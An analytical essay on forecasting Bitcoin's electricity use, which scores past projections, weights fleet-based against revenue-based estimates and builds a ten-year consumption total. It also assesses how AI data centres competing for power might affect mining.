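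Official US energy forecasts from 1982 onwards look much better. O'Neill and Desai (2005), in *Accuracy of past projections of US energy consumption*, found an average error of about 4% at 10 to 13 years and about half that at shorter horizons. But the forecasts overestimated both economic growth and the fall in energy use per dollar of output. At ten years or more, each error exceeded 15%, and the two largely cancelled out. Errors can cancel in the same way when a forecaster multiplies hashrate by J/TH, because faster hardware progress tends to come with a higher hashrate. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that either input was right.

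Forecasts of Bitcoin's energy use cannot achieve an error as low as 4%. National energy use usually changes by a few per cent a year, whereas the Cambridge index of Bitcoin's electricity use fell by about a quarter in three months in 2024.

#### The internet and the electric grid

In 1999 an article in *Forbes* predicted that half of the American electric grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade. The IEA recalled that forecast in 2019 when discussing headlines about Bitcoin, some of which had predicted that the network would use as much electricity as the United States that year and need the whole world's energy supply a year later. Bitcoin used 29 TWh in the first half of 2019, or about 58 TWh a year at that rate. The United States uses about 4,000 TWh a year, so the prediction for 2019 was too high by a factor of nearly 70.

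The *Forbes* prediction was also far too high. Even in 2026, after years of growth in AI, the IEA expected data centres to use only 6% of American electricity, according to S&P Global. Data centres are just part of the digital economy, but adding networks and personal computers would not bring the figure near half.

The failed forecast of the internet's energy use is only partly a reason to dismiss high forecasts for Bitcoin, though people often cite it as one. The IEA attributes that failure mainly to rapid gains in the efficiency of computers and networks, but in mining the rebound effect cancels most or all of such gains. The Bitcoin forecasts that made headlines failed because miners' income limited how much energy they could buy. In both cases, forecasters extended a period of very fast early growth without asking what would eventually limit it.

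#### Research on long-range forecasting

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) is a review, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Muehlhauser concluded that past exercises teach very little about how accurate such forecasts are. Most of the forecasts were too vague to score, and forecasters seldom stated how confident they were. Even when a forecast was precise, the facts needed to check it could be hard to find. Reviewers also usually could not compare a forecast with a simple baseline, such as assuming no change, so a correct answer might only mean that the question was easy.

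None of the Bitcoin forecasters scored here gave probabilities, but their forecasts can be compared with a simple baseline that assumes no change in energy use. De Vries estimated that the network was using at least 2.55 GW in March 2018. At that rate it would use 22 TWh in a year, about half of the actual total. His income method forecast 67 TWh, which was 22 TWh too high, while the lower-bound baseline was 23 TWh too low. Over that year, the income method was therefore about as far off as assuming no change.

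In 2021 the baseline was much more accurate than de Vries's first forecast. The baseline was the pre-revision index's estimate at the start of January, 96 TWh a year, which was 8% above the revised total for 2021 and within 1% of the revised total for 2022. De Vries's forecast was about double both totals.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) compares forecasts by specialists and well-informed generalists. In 1988 and 1997, both groups estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders within 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists did better on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also declined faster with time on borders.

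The researchers chose these questions because the answers change slowly and rarely, which gave the forecasters a better chance than usual. Bitcoin's subsidy schedule is even more predictable than those answers, but its price is much less predictable. The study suggests that forecasters should set their confidence separately for each quantity, even at the same horizon. A mining expert may have an advantage in forecasting how long machines last or how fast fleets improve, but none in forecasting the coin's price in 2040.

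### Scores and recurring errors

The table shows the forecasts that have a usable outcome. The outcome for Jiang and colleagues' forecast is the worldwide total, because nobody has a good figure for covert mining in China.

| Forecast | Method | Years ahead | Forecast (TWh) | Outcome (TWh) | Main cause of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mora and colleagues, typical case for 2020 | Payments × energy per payment | 2 | about 12,000 | about 60 | Payments don't drive consumption |
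| De Vries, March 2018 | Miners' income | Under 1 | 67 | 45 | Coin price collapsed |
| De Vries, January 2021 | Miners' income | 1 to 2 | up to 184 | 89 to 96 | Machines and sites were scarce, then the price fell |
| De Vries, early 2021, updated | Miners' income | 1 to 2 | up to 241 | 89 to 96 | As above, from a higher price |
| Jiang and colleagues, China in 2024 | Simulation of the industry | 3 | 297 | 137 to 183, worldwide | China's ban, and too much growth |
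| IEA, all cryptocurrencies in 2026 | Growth from 2022 level | 2 to 3 | 160 | about 183, Bitcoin only | Within the uncertainty of the outcome |

Six forecasts from four groups are far too few to show how error grows as forecasts look further ahead. The best and the worst of them both looked about two years ahead. Three of the six come from one author using one method, and two of those concern the same price boom.

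The selection is also biased. Alarming forecasts attract rebuttals, which is why so much is known about Mora's mistakes. Forecasts that turn out too low get less attention. Qin and colleagues' projection, for example, is already far too low for 2026. The overestimates in the table are therefore weak evidence that forecasts of Bitcoin's energy use are generally too high.

De Vries's forecasts each projected energy use from miners' income on a single day or in a single month, and each time the price moved before miners could respond. An income-based figure is best read as the level that consumption would approach if the price held, with a separate estimate of how long that would take. Consumption may have neared the level forecast in 2018 within about six months, but it took nearly four years to near the level forecast in 2021.

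An error in the starting figure also carries through every later year. Mora's projection would have been four times too high in 2018 even with perfect growth rates. Comparing the electricity bill with miners' income would have exposed this problem, as well as the one in the projection for China. The comparison takes one multiplication and rules out any forecast in which miners spend more on power than they could plausibly earn.

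People who repeat a forecast tend to drop its conditions. Mora's forecast depended on mass adoption and Jiang's on the absence of new policy, while de Vries's 2021 figures were maximums. Headline writers turned some of these into plain predictions. A forecaster can reduce this problem by giving the probability that the condition will hold. If Jiang and colleagues had put the chance of a crackdown by 2024 at 30%, for example, readers would have known that the scenario behind the 297 TWh peak had at most a 70% chance of happening.

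## Weighing near-term against long-term estimates

In a long-run forecast, "weight" can mean how far to trust a method at a given date or how much a given year adds to the total. The fleet-based estimate deserves most of the trust for 2027, but 2027 and 2028 together make up only about a quarter of the expected total for the next ten years. A forecaster who confuses the two meanings may lower the estimates for distant years because they are uncertain, making the total too low.

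### How much to trust each method

In 1969 the economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published a rule for combining two forecasts of the same thing. Each forecast gets weight in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by the variance (the squared standard deviation, σ²) of its error. If the two errors are unrelated:

weight on forecast 1 = σ₂² ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Forecasts with typical errors of 10% and 20% get weights of 80% and 20%. Their weighted average has a typical error of 8.9%, slightly less than the better forecast alone.

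The errors of the fleet-based and revenue-based estimates are related, because both estimates depend on the coin's price. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the rule becomes:

weight on forecast 1 = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

This version can give a forecast a negative weight. If two forecasts have errors of 30% and 40%, and those errors have a correlation of 0.8, it gives the better forecast a weight of 110% and the other −10%. The combined forecast is then hardly more accurate than the better one alone.

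An easier approach is to split each error into the part that comes from the coin's price and the part that comes from the method. If both estimates respond equally to the price, the price error cancels out of the formula, and the simple rule works on the method errors. The forecaster then adds the price error back into the final range, since no mixture of the two methods can remove it.

The table does this for one to five years ahead, using rough guesses of each method's error. The fleet-based estimate starts with a 12% error in today's level, and its assumed growth rate could be wrong by another 12 percentage points a year even if the price forecast were perfect. The revenue-based estimate has a permanent error of about 24%, because the electricity share and the price of power are uncertain. It also has a timing error, because miners take time to adjust to a change in income. That error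 starts at 60% and shrinks by 30% a year. The 30% rate is a compromise between the six months that miners took to adjust in 2018 and the four years they took after 2021.

| Years ahead | Fleet-based error | Revenue-based error | Weight on fleet-based | Error of weighted average | Error of simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 48% | 89% | 16% | 26% |
| 2 | 27% | 38% | 67% | 22% | 23% |
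| 3 | 38% | 32% | 41% | 24% | 25% |
| 4 | 49% | 28% | 24% | 24% | 28% |
| 5 | 61% | 26% | 15% | 24% | 33% |

(The errors are standard deviations of logarithms, which are close to percentages when they are small.)

Some evidence supports the low one-year error. According to Hashrate Index's *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (2025), the company had estimated that a fall in bitcoin's price from $125,000 to $92,500 would push about 8% of the hashrate offline. By the end of November 2025, the hashrate had dropped by about 9%. This evidence covers only one quarter, and the company estimated the effect of a price fall without having to predict the fall itself.

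Both methods share the error from the coin's price, and ignoring this leads to bad weights. At 50% yearly volatility, the price alone produces an error of about 112% after five years. If a forecaster added that error to both methods but treated their total errors as unrelated, the fleet-based estimate would get 45% of the weight instead of 15%. The calculated combined error would be 85%, when the true one is at least 114%.

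### The case for a simple average

Weighting forecasts by their measured errors often gives worse results than averaging them equally. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, traces the term to James Stock and Mark Watson in 2004. The usual explanation is that the forecaster has to estimate the weights from past errors, and a short record gives poor estimates. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes results showing that an estimated optimal weight can be further from the true optimal weight than an equal weight is.

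The problem would be severe for Bitcoin. Suppose both methods had made forecasts in six past years, were equally good, and had errors with a correlation of 0.7. The right weight would be 50%, but the estimated weight would have a standard error of about 49 percentage points, so it could easily come out at 5% or 95%. Nobody has even six such pairs of forecasts, so the errors in the table are judgements.

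The table also shows that a simple average is good enough in years two and three, when it is at most one point worse than the weighted average. This fits the finding in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) that two sets of weights must differ a great deal before the difference in accuracy means much. At one year and at five, one method is much better than the other, so an equal average gives too much weight to the worse one.

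A forecaster who distrusts the guessed errors can use the fleet-based estimate for the first year, a simple average for years two and three, and the revenue-based estimate after that. Based on the table's figures, the error in any year is at most 15% higher than with the precise weights.

### When the two estimates disagree

The two methods gave different estimates for late July 2026. ChinaTechNews put the hashrate at 868 EH/s, which implies 163 TWh a year at J.P. Morgan's efficiency figure of 21.5 J/TH. Miners were earning about $10.4 billion a year with bitcoin near $63,000. At $50 per MWh, that income would buy 124 TWh a year if they spent 60% of it on electricity, and 207 TWh if they spent all of it.

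The 163 TWh figure needs three corrections, which nearly cancel. It is based on a hashrate of 868 EH/s, but the difficulty set on 25 July implies 904 EH/s, so the lower number probably came from a short, unlucky run of blocks. The figure also leaves out site overhead. Its efficiency of 21.5 J/TH is a 2025 average from before many old machines shut down.

*Bitcoin mining stocks end 2025 strong despite December slump* (Wang, 2026) reports a later J.P. Morgan estimate of 20 J/TH for fleet efficiency and an average hashrate of 1,045 EH/s for December 2025. At that hashrate, Cambridge's preliminary 190 TWh implies 20.8 J/TH, rather than the 19 J/TH that a hashrate of 1,120 EH/s would give, so the two sources differ by only 4% for the end of 2025. After the shutdowns of 2026, 19 J/TH is a reasonable figure for the current fleet.

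The table uses 19 J/TH and 10% overhead throughout, and leaves out fees. The revenue-based column uses a 65% electricity share.

| Date in 2026 | Hashrate (EH/s) | Coin price | Fleet-based (TWh a year) | Revenue-based (TWh a year) | If all income went on power (TWh a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | 904 | $63,100 | 166 | 135 | 207 |
| 29 October | 1,062 | $81,287 | 194 | 174 | 267 |
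| 27 November | 1,039 | $59,864 | 190 | 128 | 197 |
| 7 December | about 970 | $47,600 | 178 | 102 | 156 |

The December price comes from BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin steadies above near-3-year low, but worries over AI risks persist* (2026), which reports a low of $40,953 the weekend before. The December hashrate is an estimate based on the 6.59% difficulty cut that Belov expected at the next adjustment.

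By December the network was using more electricity than miners could have bought with their entire income at $50 per MWh. The gap has four possible explanations, and the next table shows how large each effect would have to be to account for the whole gap by itself.

| Explanation | Late July | 7 December |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will shut down, until the hashrate reaches | 736 EH/s | 555 EH/s |
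| Miners pay less for power than assumed | $36/MWh | $17/MWh |
| Miners spend a larger share of income on power | 80% | 114% |
| The coin's price will rise to | $77,500 | $83,000 |

In July each of these was believable. The Block's *JPMorgan says bitcoin mining economics have 'worsened'* (2026) reports that in June J.P. Morgan estimated the cost of producing a coin at $78,000, almost the same as the required price, and thought about 20% of miners were losing money. A forecaster who relied on the revenue-based estimate would have expected consumption to fall. Instead the price rose 29% in three months, the hashrate rose 17%, and the gap narrowed to 12%, which is within the error of the fleet-based estimate.

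In December, two of the explanations are not enough on their own, because a share of 114% can't last and hardly any miners can buy power at $17 per MWh. The network will therefore very likely shrink somewhat unless the price recovers soon. With the coin at $47,600, the illustrative fleet from the earlier shut-off calculation would settle at about 855 EH/s and 146 TWh. The rest of the gap would close more slowly, as miners put off replacing worn machines.

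#### Telling the explanations apart

Several difficulty cuts in a row while the coin's price is steady would be a sign that the network is shrinking, since machines would then be leaving because of the existing price.

If miners were getting cheaper power, hashrate would move to countries where electricity is cheap. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) gives some evidence of this. American hashrate fell from 375 to 345 EH/s between the March and June estimates, while Paraguay, Ethiopia and Laos each had more hashrate than a year earlier. But those three countries together had only 75 EH/s, about 8% of the network. If all their miners paid $30 per MWh instead of $50, the world average would fall by $1.60. J.P. Morgan's average of $45 is a better reason to think that $50 is slightly too high.

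The electricity share is harder to estimate, because it rises automatically when the coin's price falls. J.P. Morgan's gross margins subtract only the power bill, so they give the share directly. It rose from 43% in the third quarter of 2025 to 56% in December. A lasting rise would require miners to spend less on machines, and there are signs of that. Wang reports that five large operators cut investment by about $260 million in the third quarter of 2025 and moved money from mining machines to other computing. The rise would count as lasting if the share stayed high after the coin's price had been steady for a year.

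Miners who expect the price to rise have a reason to buy machines, but not to run them at a loss. On 6 December, the owner of an Antminer S19K Pro could have switched it off and used the electricity money to buy 45% more bitcoin than it would have mined. The exceptions are owners who must pay for electricity whether or not they use it, and those who would find it expensive to restart. Optimism about the price should therefore appear in orders for new machines, and a high hashrate alone is poor evidence of it.

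### A ten-year total

The forecast below covers 2027 to 2036. The coin's price starts at $47,600, and the median path grows by 5% a year after allowing for changes in the price of electricity. The 5% rate is a judgement between the price's growth of about 10% a year from April 2022 to April 2026 and its lack of net growth from April 2022 to December 2026.

The revenue-based column assumes a 65% electricity share, power at $50 per MWh, and fees that stay at $1,150 a block. The fleet-based column applies the shut-off calculation to the illustrative fleet. Miners add 150 EH/s at 12 J/TH in 2027 and 100 EH/s in each later year, with each batch using 1 J/TH less than the one before. The weights come from the table of errors, and from 2032 the forecast uses only the revenue-based estimate.

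| Year | New coins | Median price | Fleet-based (TWh) | Revenue-based (TWh) | Weight on fleet-based | Forecast (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 164,250 | $49,000 | 147 | 105 | 89% | 142 |
| 2028 | 105,120 | $51,000 | 96 | 71 | 67% | 88 |
| 2029 | 82,125 | $54,000 | 85 | 58 | 41% | 69 |
| 2030 | 82,125 | $56,000 | 89 | 61 | 24% | 68 |
| 2031 | 82,125 | $59,000 | 88 | 64 | 15% | 68 |
| 2032 | 52,560 | $62,000 | | 43 | | 43 |
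| 2033 | 41,063 | $65,000 | | 36 | | 36 |
| 2034 | 41,063 | $69,000 | | 37 | | 37 |
| 2035 | 41,063 | $72,000 | | 39 | | 39 |
| 2036 | 26,280 | $76,000 | | 27 | | 27 |

The last column adds up to 617 TWh, which would be the total if the price followed its median path exactly. The median total is a little higher, because the median of a sum generally differs from the sum of the medians.

#### The range and the mean

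J.P. Morgan measured the coin's yearly volatility at 48% in November 2025 and 39% in December. A forecaster who wants to allow for shocks like the latest one might use 50%. For each 1% change in price, consumption is assumed to change by 0.6% in the fleet-based part and by 1% in the revenue-based part.

The usual way to get the range is to simulate thousands of price paths, but an approximation that traders use for options on average prices avoids this. It calculates expected total consumption for each value of the weighted average of the decade's price shocks, then takes the totals at the middle value and near the two ends. This gives a median of about 680 TWh.

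The table changes one input at a time and shows the effect on that total.

| Input | Range | Ten-year total (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin price shocks | Middle 80% of paths | 330 to 1,930 |
| Median price growth | 0 to 10% a year | 570 to 810 |
| Fees per block | $1,150 to $25,600 (June 2021) | 680 to 850 |
| Electricity share | 50 to 80% | 590 to 770 |
| Price of power | $60 to $40/MWh | 640 to 740 |
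| Starting level | 15% too high or too low | 640 to 720 |

Price shocks account for more than nine-tenths of the variance, excluding fees, which are too uncertain to be given a spread. Including the other inputs widens the 80% range only to about 300 to 2,000 TWh.

Hardware efficiency has no row of its own. The forecasts for the fleet in 2036 ran from 2.4 to 9.0 J/TH, but efficiency affects long-run consumption almost entirely through the electricity share, and the 50 to 80% range for that share already covers this effect. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend more time on price scenarios than on the next generation of chips.

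The mean is about 1,000 TWh, nearly 50% above the median, and about three in ten possible futures exceed the mean. Capping the coin's price at $1.5 million would lower the mean by only about 5%, because few price paths get that high within ten years.

| Period | Total on the median path (TWh) | Share | Mean (TWh) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 230 | 37% | 243 | 24% |
| 2029–2031 | 205 | 33% | 295 | 29% |
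| 2032–2036 | 182 | 30% | 463 | 46% |

The last five years of the forecast matter most for the mean, although they matter least for the median path. Someone planning for the most likely outcome can therefore concentrate on the next few years, but estimating expected emissions requires careful attention to the 2030s, even though the forecast for that period is poor.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance keeps a running sum of its daily best guesses, so readers can score this total after 2036 by subtracting the sum at the end of 2026 from the sum at the end of 2036. Both figures must come from the same version of the index.

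### Arguments for relying on one method or period

Some forecasters would project energy use only two or three years ahead. Long-range forecasts have a weak record, and even a good method can't predict the coin's price in 2035. This limit is sensible for decisions that cover no more than the next two years, such as how much reserve power a grid operator needs next winter.

Leaving the years after 2028 out of a ten-year total amounts to forecasting zero consumption for them, and drops three-quarters of the mean. Assuming that today's 178 TWh a year will continue gives 1,780 TWh, more than two and a half times the median. On the assumptions above, the true total has only about a one-in-eight chance of being that high.

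Others would use miners' income throughout, because it sets a limit that trend extrapolation leaves out. The ten-year total would then be 541 TWh on the median path, 12% below the combined forecast. The choice of method affects the total less than whether the price grows at 0% or 10% a year. The method matters much more for 2027, when income alone gives 105 TWh and the combined forecast gives 142 TWh. Between July and October 2026, consumption moved further from July's income-based estimate, and the estimate itself changed, which is a reason not to rely on income for short-range forecasts.

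The most serious objection to the combined forecast is that it contradicts the recent trend. Bitcoin's consumption has roughly doubled since 2021, yet the forecast has it falling by 85% by 2036. That prediction is unusual, and the trend has continued before when pessimists expected it to end.

But the trend arose because increases in the coin's price more than made up for most of the halvings. For consumption still to be 178 TWh in 2036, the price would have to be about $520,000 that year, unless fees recover or miners' costs change a great deal. Assuming a median price of $76,000 and 50% volatility, the chance of a price at least that high is about one in ten. A forecaster who thinks it is more likely should raise the assumed price growth rather than change the method.

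### Discounting uncertainty and discounting costs

The wide range of the forecast already reflects how little is known about the 2030s, and this uncertainty raises the mean. Counting the 2030s at, say, half their forecast value because they are uncertain would cut the mean from 1,000 to about 670 TWh with no change in the network itself, so the new estimate would be too low.

A sound way to act on doubt about a distant estimate is to move it part of the way towards a simple, plausible baseline. Halving a forecast moves it towards zero, and nothing in the network's history suggests its energy use will fall that far. Moving the 2036 figure towards a baseline of no change would raise it.

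Future costs should be discounted after the energy forecast is made. People usually value a dollar spent in 2036 less than one spent now, since they could invest the money in the meantime. At $50 per MWh, the mean of 1,000 TWh costs $50 billion, which has a present value of about $42 billion at a discount rate of 4% a year. Discounting doesn't change the 1,000 TWh total, because a terawatt-hour is the same amount of energy whether it is used in 2027 or 2036.

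Raising the discount rate to allow for risk mixes the value of time with doubt about the forecast. At 15% a year, the same electricity bill has a present value of $28 billion, but a reader can't tell how much of the reduction comes from each. It is clearer to give the range in TWh first, then the cost at a stated rate. The case for a high rate is weaker still for emissions, since economists generally estimate that a tonne released later does more damage.

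A forecaster can reasonably spend less effort on distant years without giving them less weight. Someone who revises the forecast every year will have many chances to correct the 2036 figure before it matters, but only one or two to correct the 2027 figure.

### When to change the forecast

The price needs the most frequent updates. Under the random-walk model, a change in today's price moves the whole future path by the same percentage, so estimates for distant years should change by that full percentage and estimates for near years by about two-thirds of it. Between 27 November and 7 December the price fell by 20%, which lowers the ten-year median from about 825 to 680 TWh. A monthly update is usually enough because the price is so volatile. On 7 December it was 16% above its low of the previous weekend.

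A forecaster who assumes that bitcoin's price will rebound from its latest fall needs evidence that buyers and sellers lacked. The fall was caused by news that AI had found weaknesses in some encryption. The Korea Times' *Bitcoin falls below $50,000 for first time since 2024* (2026) quotes the analyst Fawad Razaqzada, who pointed out that nobody had demonstrated a practical quantum attack. The fall may therefore look like a panic, but buyers and sellers knew this too, and the price already reflects it.

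Analysts' price targets deserve little weight unless they come with a record of past accuracy. BNN Bloomberg reports that Geoff Kendrick of Standard Chartered halved his forecast for the end of 2027 from $200,000 to $100,000 after the price fell. The new target may prove right, but a target revised after the price has already moved adds little information beyond the price itself.

The precision rule also works for new measurements:

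- A hashrate reading from 2,016 blocks has a random error of about 2%. If the forecast for that date had an error of 10%, the reading gets 96% of the weight, so it should simply replace the forecast.
- A new survey of fleet efficiency might have an error of 10%, against 12% for the current estimate. It would get 59% of the weight. If Cambridge's full report implied 21 J/TH for today's fleet, the estimate should move from 19 to about 20.2.

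The fleet-based estimate should get more weight as the forecast year gets closer, because miners will already have ordered or installed more of the machines that will be running then. For 2029, now three years ahead, it gets 41% of the weight. By the end of 2027, when 2029 will be two years ahead, it will get 67%.

Some updates to the forecast are best decided before the results are known, so that a surprising result isn't explained away. If the coin's price stays within about 20% of $47,600 through 2027 and consumption is still above 130 TWh at the end of 2027, the 65% electricity share is probably too low, or power is cheaper than $50 per MWh. At $50 per MWh, even an 80% share of that year's expected income would buy only 129 TWh. If consumption has fallen to about 105 TWh, the share should stay at 65%. The April 2028 halving will be a second test, and both methods will need recalculating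 after the first few difficulty adjustments that follow.

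## Handling second-order predictions that lack direct evidence

The ten-year forecast allows for the coin's price, the halvings and the replacement of old machines. It leaves out other changes that people expect to affect Bitcoin's electricity use. Some think AI data centres will take miners' power, some that Bitcoin will give up proof of work, and some that mining will speed up the building of wind and solar plants.

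Second-order predictions are claims about how people or markets will react to a first change. "AI companies will build more data centres and use more electricity" is a first-order prediction, which anyone can check by counting data centres and reading meters. "Miners will lose their power to AI companies, so the Bitcoin network will shrink" is a second-order prediction, because it depends on how site owners, utilities and miners respond, and on what miners in other countries do when their competitors leave.

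### Grading the evidence

The forecast already includes some second-order predictions. The shut-off calculation, for instance, assumes that miners turn off old machines when the coin's price falls. Few people would object, because miners have done this many times and analysts know roughly how large the effect is. Other claims have much less behind them:

| Grade | Example | Direct evidence | Usual place in a forecast |
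|---|---|---|---|
| Seen repeatedly | Miners switch off old machines when their income falls | The 2018 slump, the 2024 halving and the first half of 2026 | Central estimate |
| Seen once | A large coin gives up proof of work | Ethereum in 2022 | Separate scenario with its own probability |
| Only argued | AI's demand for power makes the whole Bitcoin network smaller | None | Small shift or slightly wider range |

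Direct evidence means a measurement of the claimed effect itself. Belov applies this standard to miners' record-low income in December 2026. Low income makes miners more likely to sell their bitcoin but, as Belov points out, it doesn't establish that they are selling more.

Grading each step of a claim separately helps, because a claim is only as well supported as its weakest step. For example, there is good evidence that AI companies have leased several mining sites, but nobody has measured a resulting fall in the whole network's consumption.

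### Will AI data centres outbid miners for power?

AI companies can pay far more for electricity than miners can, because electricity is a much smaller part of the cost of running AI servers. According to Belov, on 6 December an Antminer S21 XP could cover its power bill at prices up to about 5.9 cents per kWh ($59 per MWh), and an older S19K Pro only up to 3.5 cents. These limits don't account for the cost of repairs or the machines.

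Some miners have already made deals with AI companies. VanEck's *Mid-July 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026) mentions a lease between the miner TeraWulf and Anthropic, and a $6.6 billion deal by CleanSpark. CleanSpark's deal probably covers many years, but it is still very large for an industry then earning about $10.4 billion a year.

According to TheEnergyMag, Cambridge's preliminary survey results show that about 10% of the surveyed miners had allocated some power to AI or similar computing. More than 40% of the rest, or at least 36% of the whole sample, were definitely exploring it, and about 9% of the sample had definitely ruled it out. Neumueller warned that "intent to look into it is not commitment to deploy".

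These percentages are shares of firms, not of power, so a company that has moved 2% of its power to AI counts as much as one that has moved all of it. If every firm that had started or was exploring converted all its sites, miners would lose about 46% of their power, assuming those firms are of average size. If a quarter of the exploring firms went ahead and every converting firm switched a third of its power, the loss would be about 6%. The loss is probably much closer to 6% than to 46%, because conversion is expensive and many mining sites lack the fibre connections, water or cooling that AI servers need.

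Publicly listed miners have also cut their hashrate by 13.4%. That fits the AI explanation, but the fall in the coin's price would also have led them to cut it. The network's difficulty fell by less after October 2025 than J.P. Morgan's ratio implied, so AI isn't needed to explain the drop. Most of the drop had reversed by late October 2026, as the price recovered. Whether the machines that had left came back or other miners replaced them, conversion to AI had not made the network permanently smaller.

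#### Turning the claim into a number

A forecaster can turn a story like this into a number in five steps:

1. Write out every step between the first change and its effect on consumption.
2. Give each step a probability, assuming that the earlier steps have happened.
3. Estimate how large the effect would be if they all happened, and how large it could possibly be.
4. Look equally hard for reactions that would have the opposite effect, and treat them the same way.
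5. Decide whether the result should move the central estimate, widen the range or become a separate scenario.

Writing out the steps matters because people tend to find detailed stories too convincing. The probability of two events both happening can't be higher than the probability of either one, but *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that people often judge as if it could. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes one of their experiments, in which one group of forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and another estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its scenario required an extra event.

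"AI companies will outbid miners, who will sell their sites, and the network will shrink" also can't be more likely than "the network will shrink", though the added detail may make it sound so. The median path of the ten-year forecast already has consumption falling by more than half by 2030, so a fall by then would be little evidence of an effect from AI.

Tversky and Kahneman also found that people make this mistake less often when they think in counts instead of probabilities, so the table follows 100 possible futures. The claim is that from 2029, competition from AI raises the average price miners pay for power from $50 to $70 per MWh.

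| Step | Chance, given the steps above it | Futures remaining out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies still want mining sites in 2029 | 80% | 80 |
| They take enough power to push the price to $70 where miners now operate | 40% | 32 |
| Miners can't avoid the increase by moving elsewhere | 50% | 16 |

These probabilities are judgements. The 80% reflects the signed leases and the survey, in which almost nine in ten miners expected AI and similar computing to grow in their industry. The 40% is lower because many sites are hard to convert. Miners can also move to countries such as Ethiopia and Paraguay, but those countries host only a small part of the network so far.

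If all three steps happen, the revenue equation gives the size of the effect. With a 65% electricity share, miners spend about $27 on other things for each $50 of power, so if the same power costs $70, the same income buys 21% less electricity. The mean forecast for 2029 to 2036 is 758 TWh, so the loss would be about 156 TWh. Multiplying this by the 16% chance gives an expected loss of 25 TWh, or 2.5% of the ten-year mean of 1,000 TWh. If the price of power doubled to $100, the loss would be about 300 TWh, which is a reasonable upper limit.

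A common mistake with this method is to use each step's overall probability instead of its probability given the earlier steps. This usually makes the result too low, because events in a chain tend to make each other more likely. Another is to treat the chain as the only way AI could reduce mining. Other ways, such as drawing investors' money away from new mining machines, each need their own estimate.

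#### Reactions in the opposite direction

AI's demand for power could also increase Bitcoin's electricity use. Power companies may build plants and grid connections for AI data centres that never open or use less than planned, which would leave cheap electricity for miners. If this lowered miners' average electricity price to $40 per MWh from 2029, they would use 15% more electricity, or about 113 TWh over the period. A 10% chance of that adds 11 TWh to expected use, which shrinks the expected net loss to 14 TWh. Miners with AI income may also keep mining through a slump that would otherwise bankrupt them. They told Cambridge that financial resilience was one of the main reasons to diversify.

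Over a few months, the network's consumption could even rise if miners lost sites to AI companies. With the coin at $47,600, the illustrative fleet from the near-term forecast would settle at 855 EH/s, with 183 EH/s of old 30 J/TH machines switched off. Suppose AI companies then took over sites that ran 100 EH/s of 19 J/TH machines. Difficulty would fall, the remaining miners would earn more, and owners of old machines would switch them back on until the hashrate returned to 855 EH/s. Because the old machines are less efficient, consumption would rise from 146 to 156 TWh a year.

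That result needs idle machines with access to very cheap power, so it probably wouldn't last. But it shows why a forecaster can't simply reduce the network's total by the electricity that AI companies take over. Subtracting sites that have already closed would also count their closure twice, because the current hashrate no longer includes them.

AI has affected mining far more through the coin's price than through competition for power. Fears about encryption helped to cut the price by about half between 4 November and 5 December, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). The fall since late November alone has lowered the ten-year median ten times as much as competition for power is expected to. A list of AI's effects limited to electricity would have missed this.

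The claim about power therefore deserves a small downward shift in the mean, of 1 to 2%. Three observations would justify a larger one:

- Cambridge's full report, or a later survey, shows that miners have moved more than about 15% of their power to AI, measured in megawatts.
- The average electricity price that miners report rises well above $50 per MWh while prices for other industrial users stay flat.
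- The coin returns to about $80,000 before the 2028 halving, and six months later the hashrate is still below 950 EH/s. It was 1,062 EH/s at a similar price in October 2026.

### Leaving weak claims out or shrinking them

Some forecasters would leave out any effect that lacks direct evidence. Anyone can think of plausible effects that would raise or lower energy use, and forecasters mostly hear about the ones that journalists and investors find interesting. Including them makes a forecast harder to check and may make it worse. Leaving them out also stops forecasters from adjusting the total to fit a story they favour.

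Other forecasters reply that leaving an effect out amounts to estimating it at zero. Nobody believes that AI will have no effect at all on miners' power, so zero is also a guess. Leaving the effect out also makes the forecast range too narrow, because the range then excludes the uncertainty about the effect's size.

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator, objected to people choosing charities by multiplying rough guesses and acting on the result. He argued that people should still use a rough estimate, but only after moving it towards a prior, meaning what they would have expected before seeing the estimate, and that they should move rougher estimates further.

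Karnofsky's simplest example comes from BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by readers' reviews. It starts every beer with the equivalent of ten reviews at the average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores 3.97, while one with a hundred scores 4.88. The site treats three reviews as weak evidence that a beer is good.

For estimates with normally distributed errors, the adjustment uses the same precision rule that combines fleet-based and revenue-based estimates. The AI story claims a 16% fall in the ten-year total. Suppose its typical error is also 16%, so the true fall could easily be zero or twice as large. Suppose too that reactions of this sort usually change the total by about 5% in either direction. Then:

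weight on the claim = 5² ÷ (5² + 16²) ≈ 9%

adjusted effect = 9% × 16% ≈ 1.4%

This is the same as the net effect from the chain of steps, although the agreement is partly luck because both rest on guesses.

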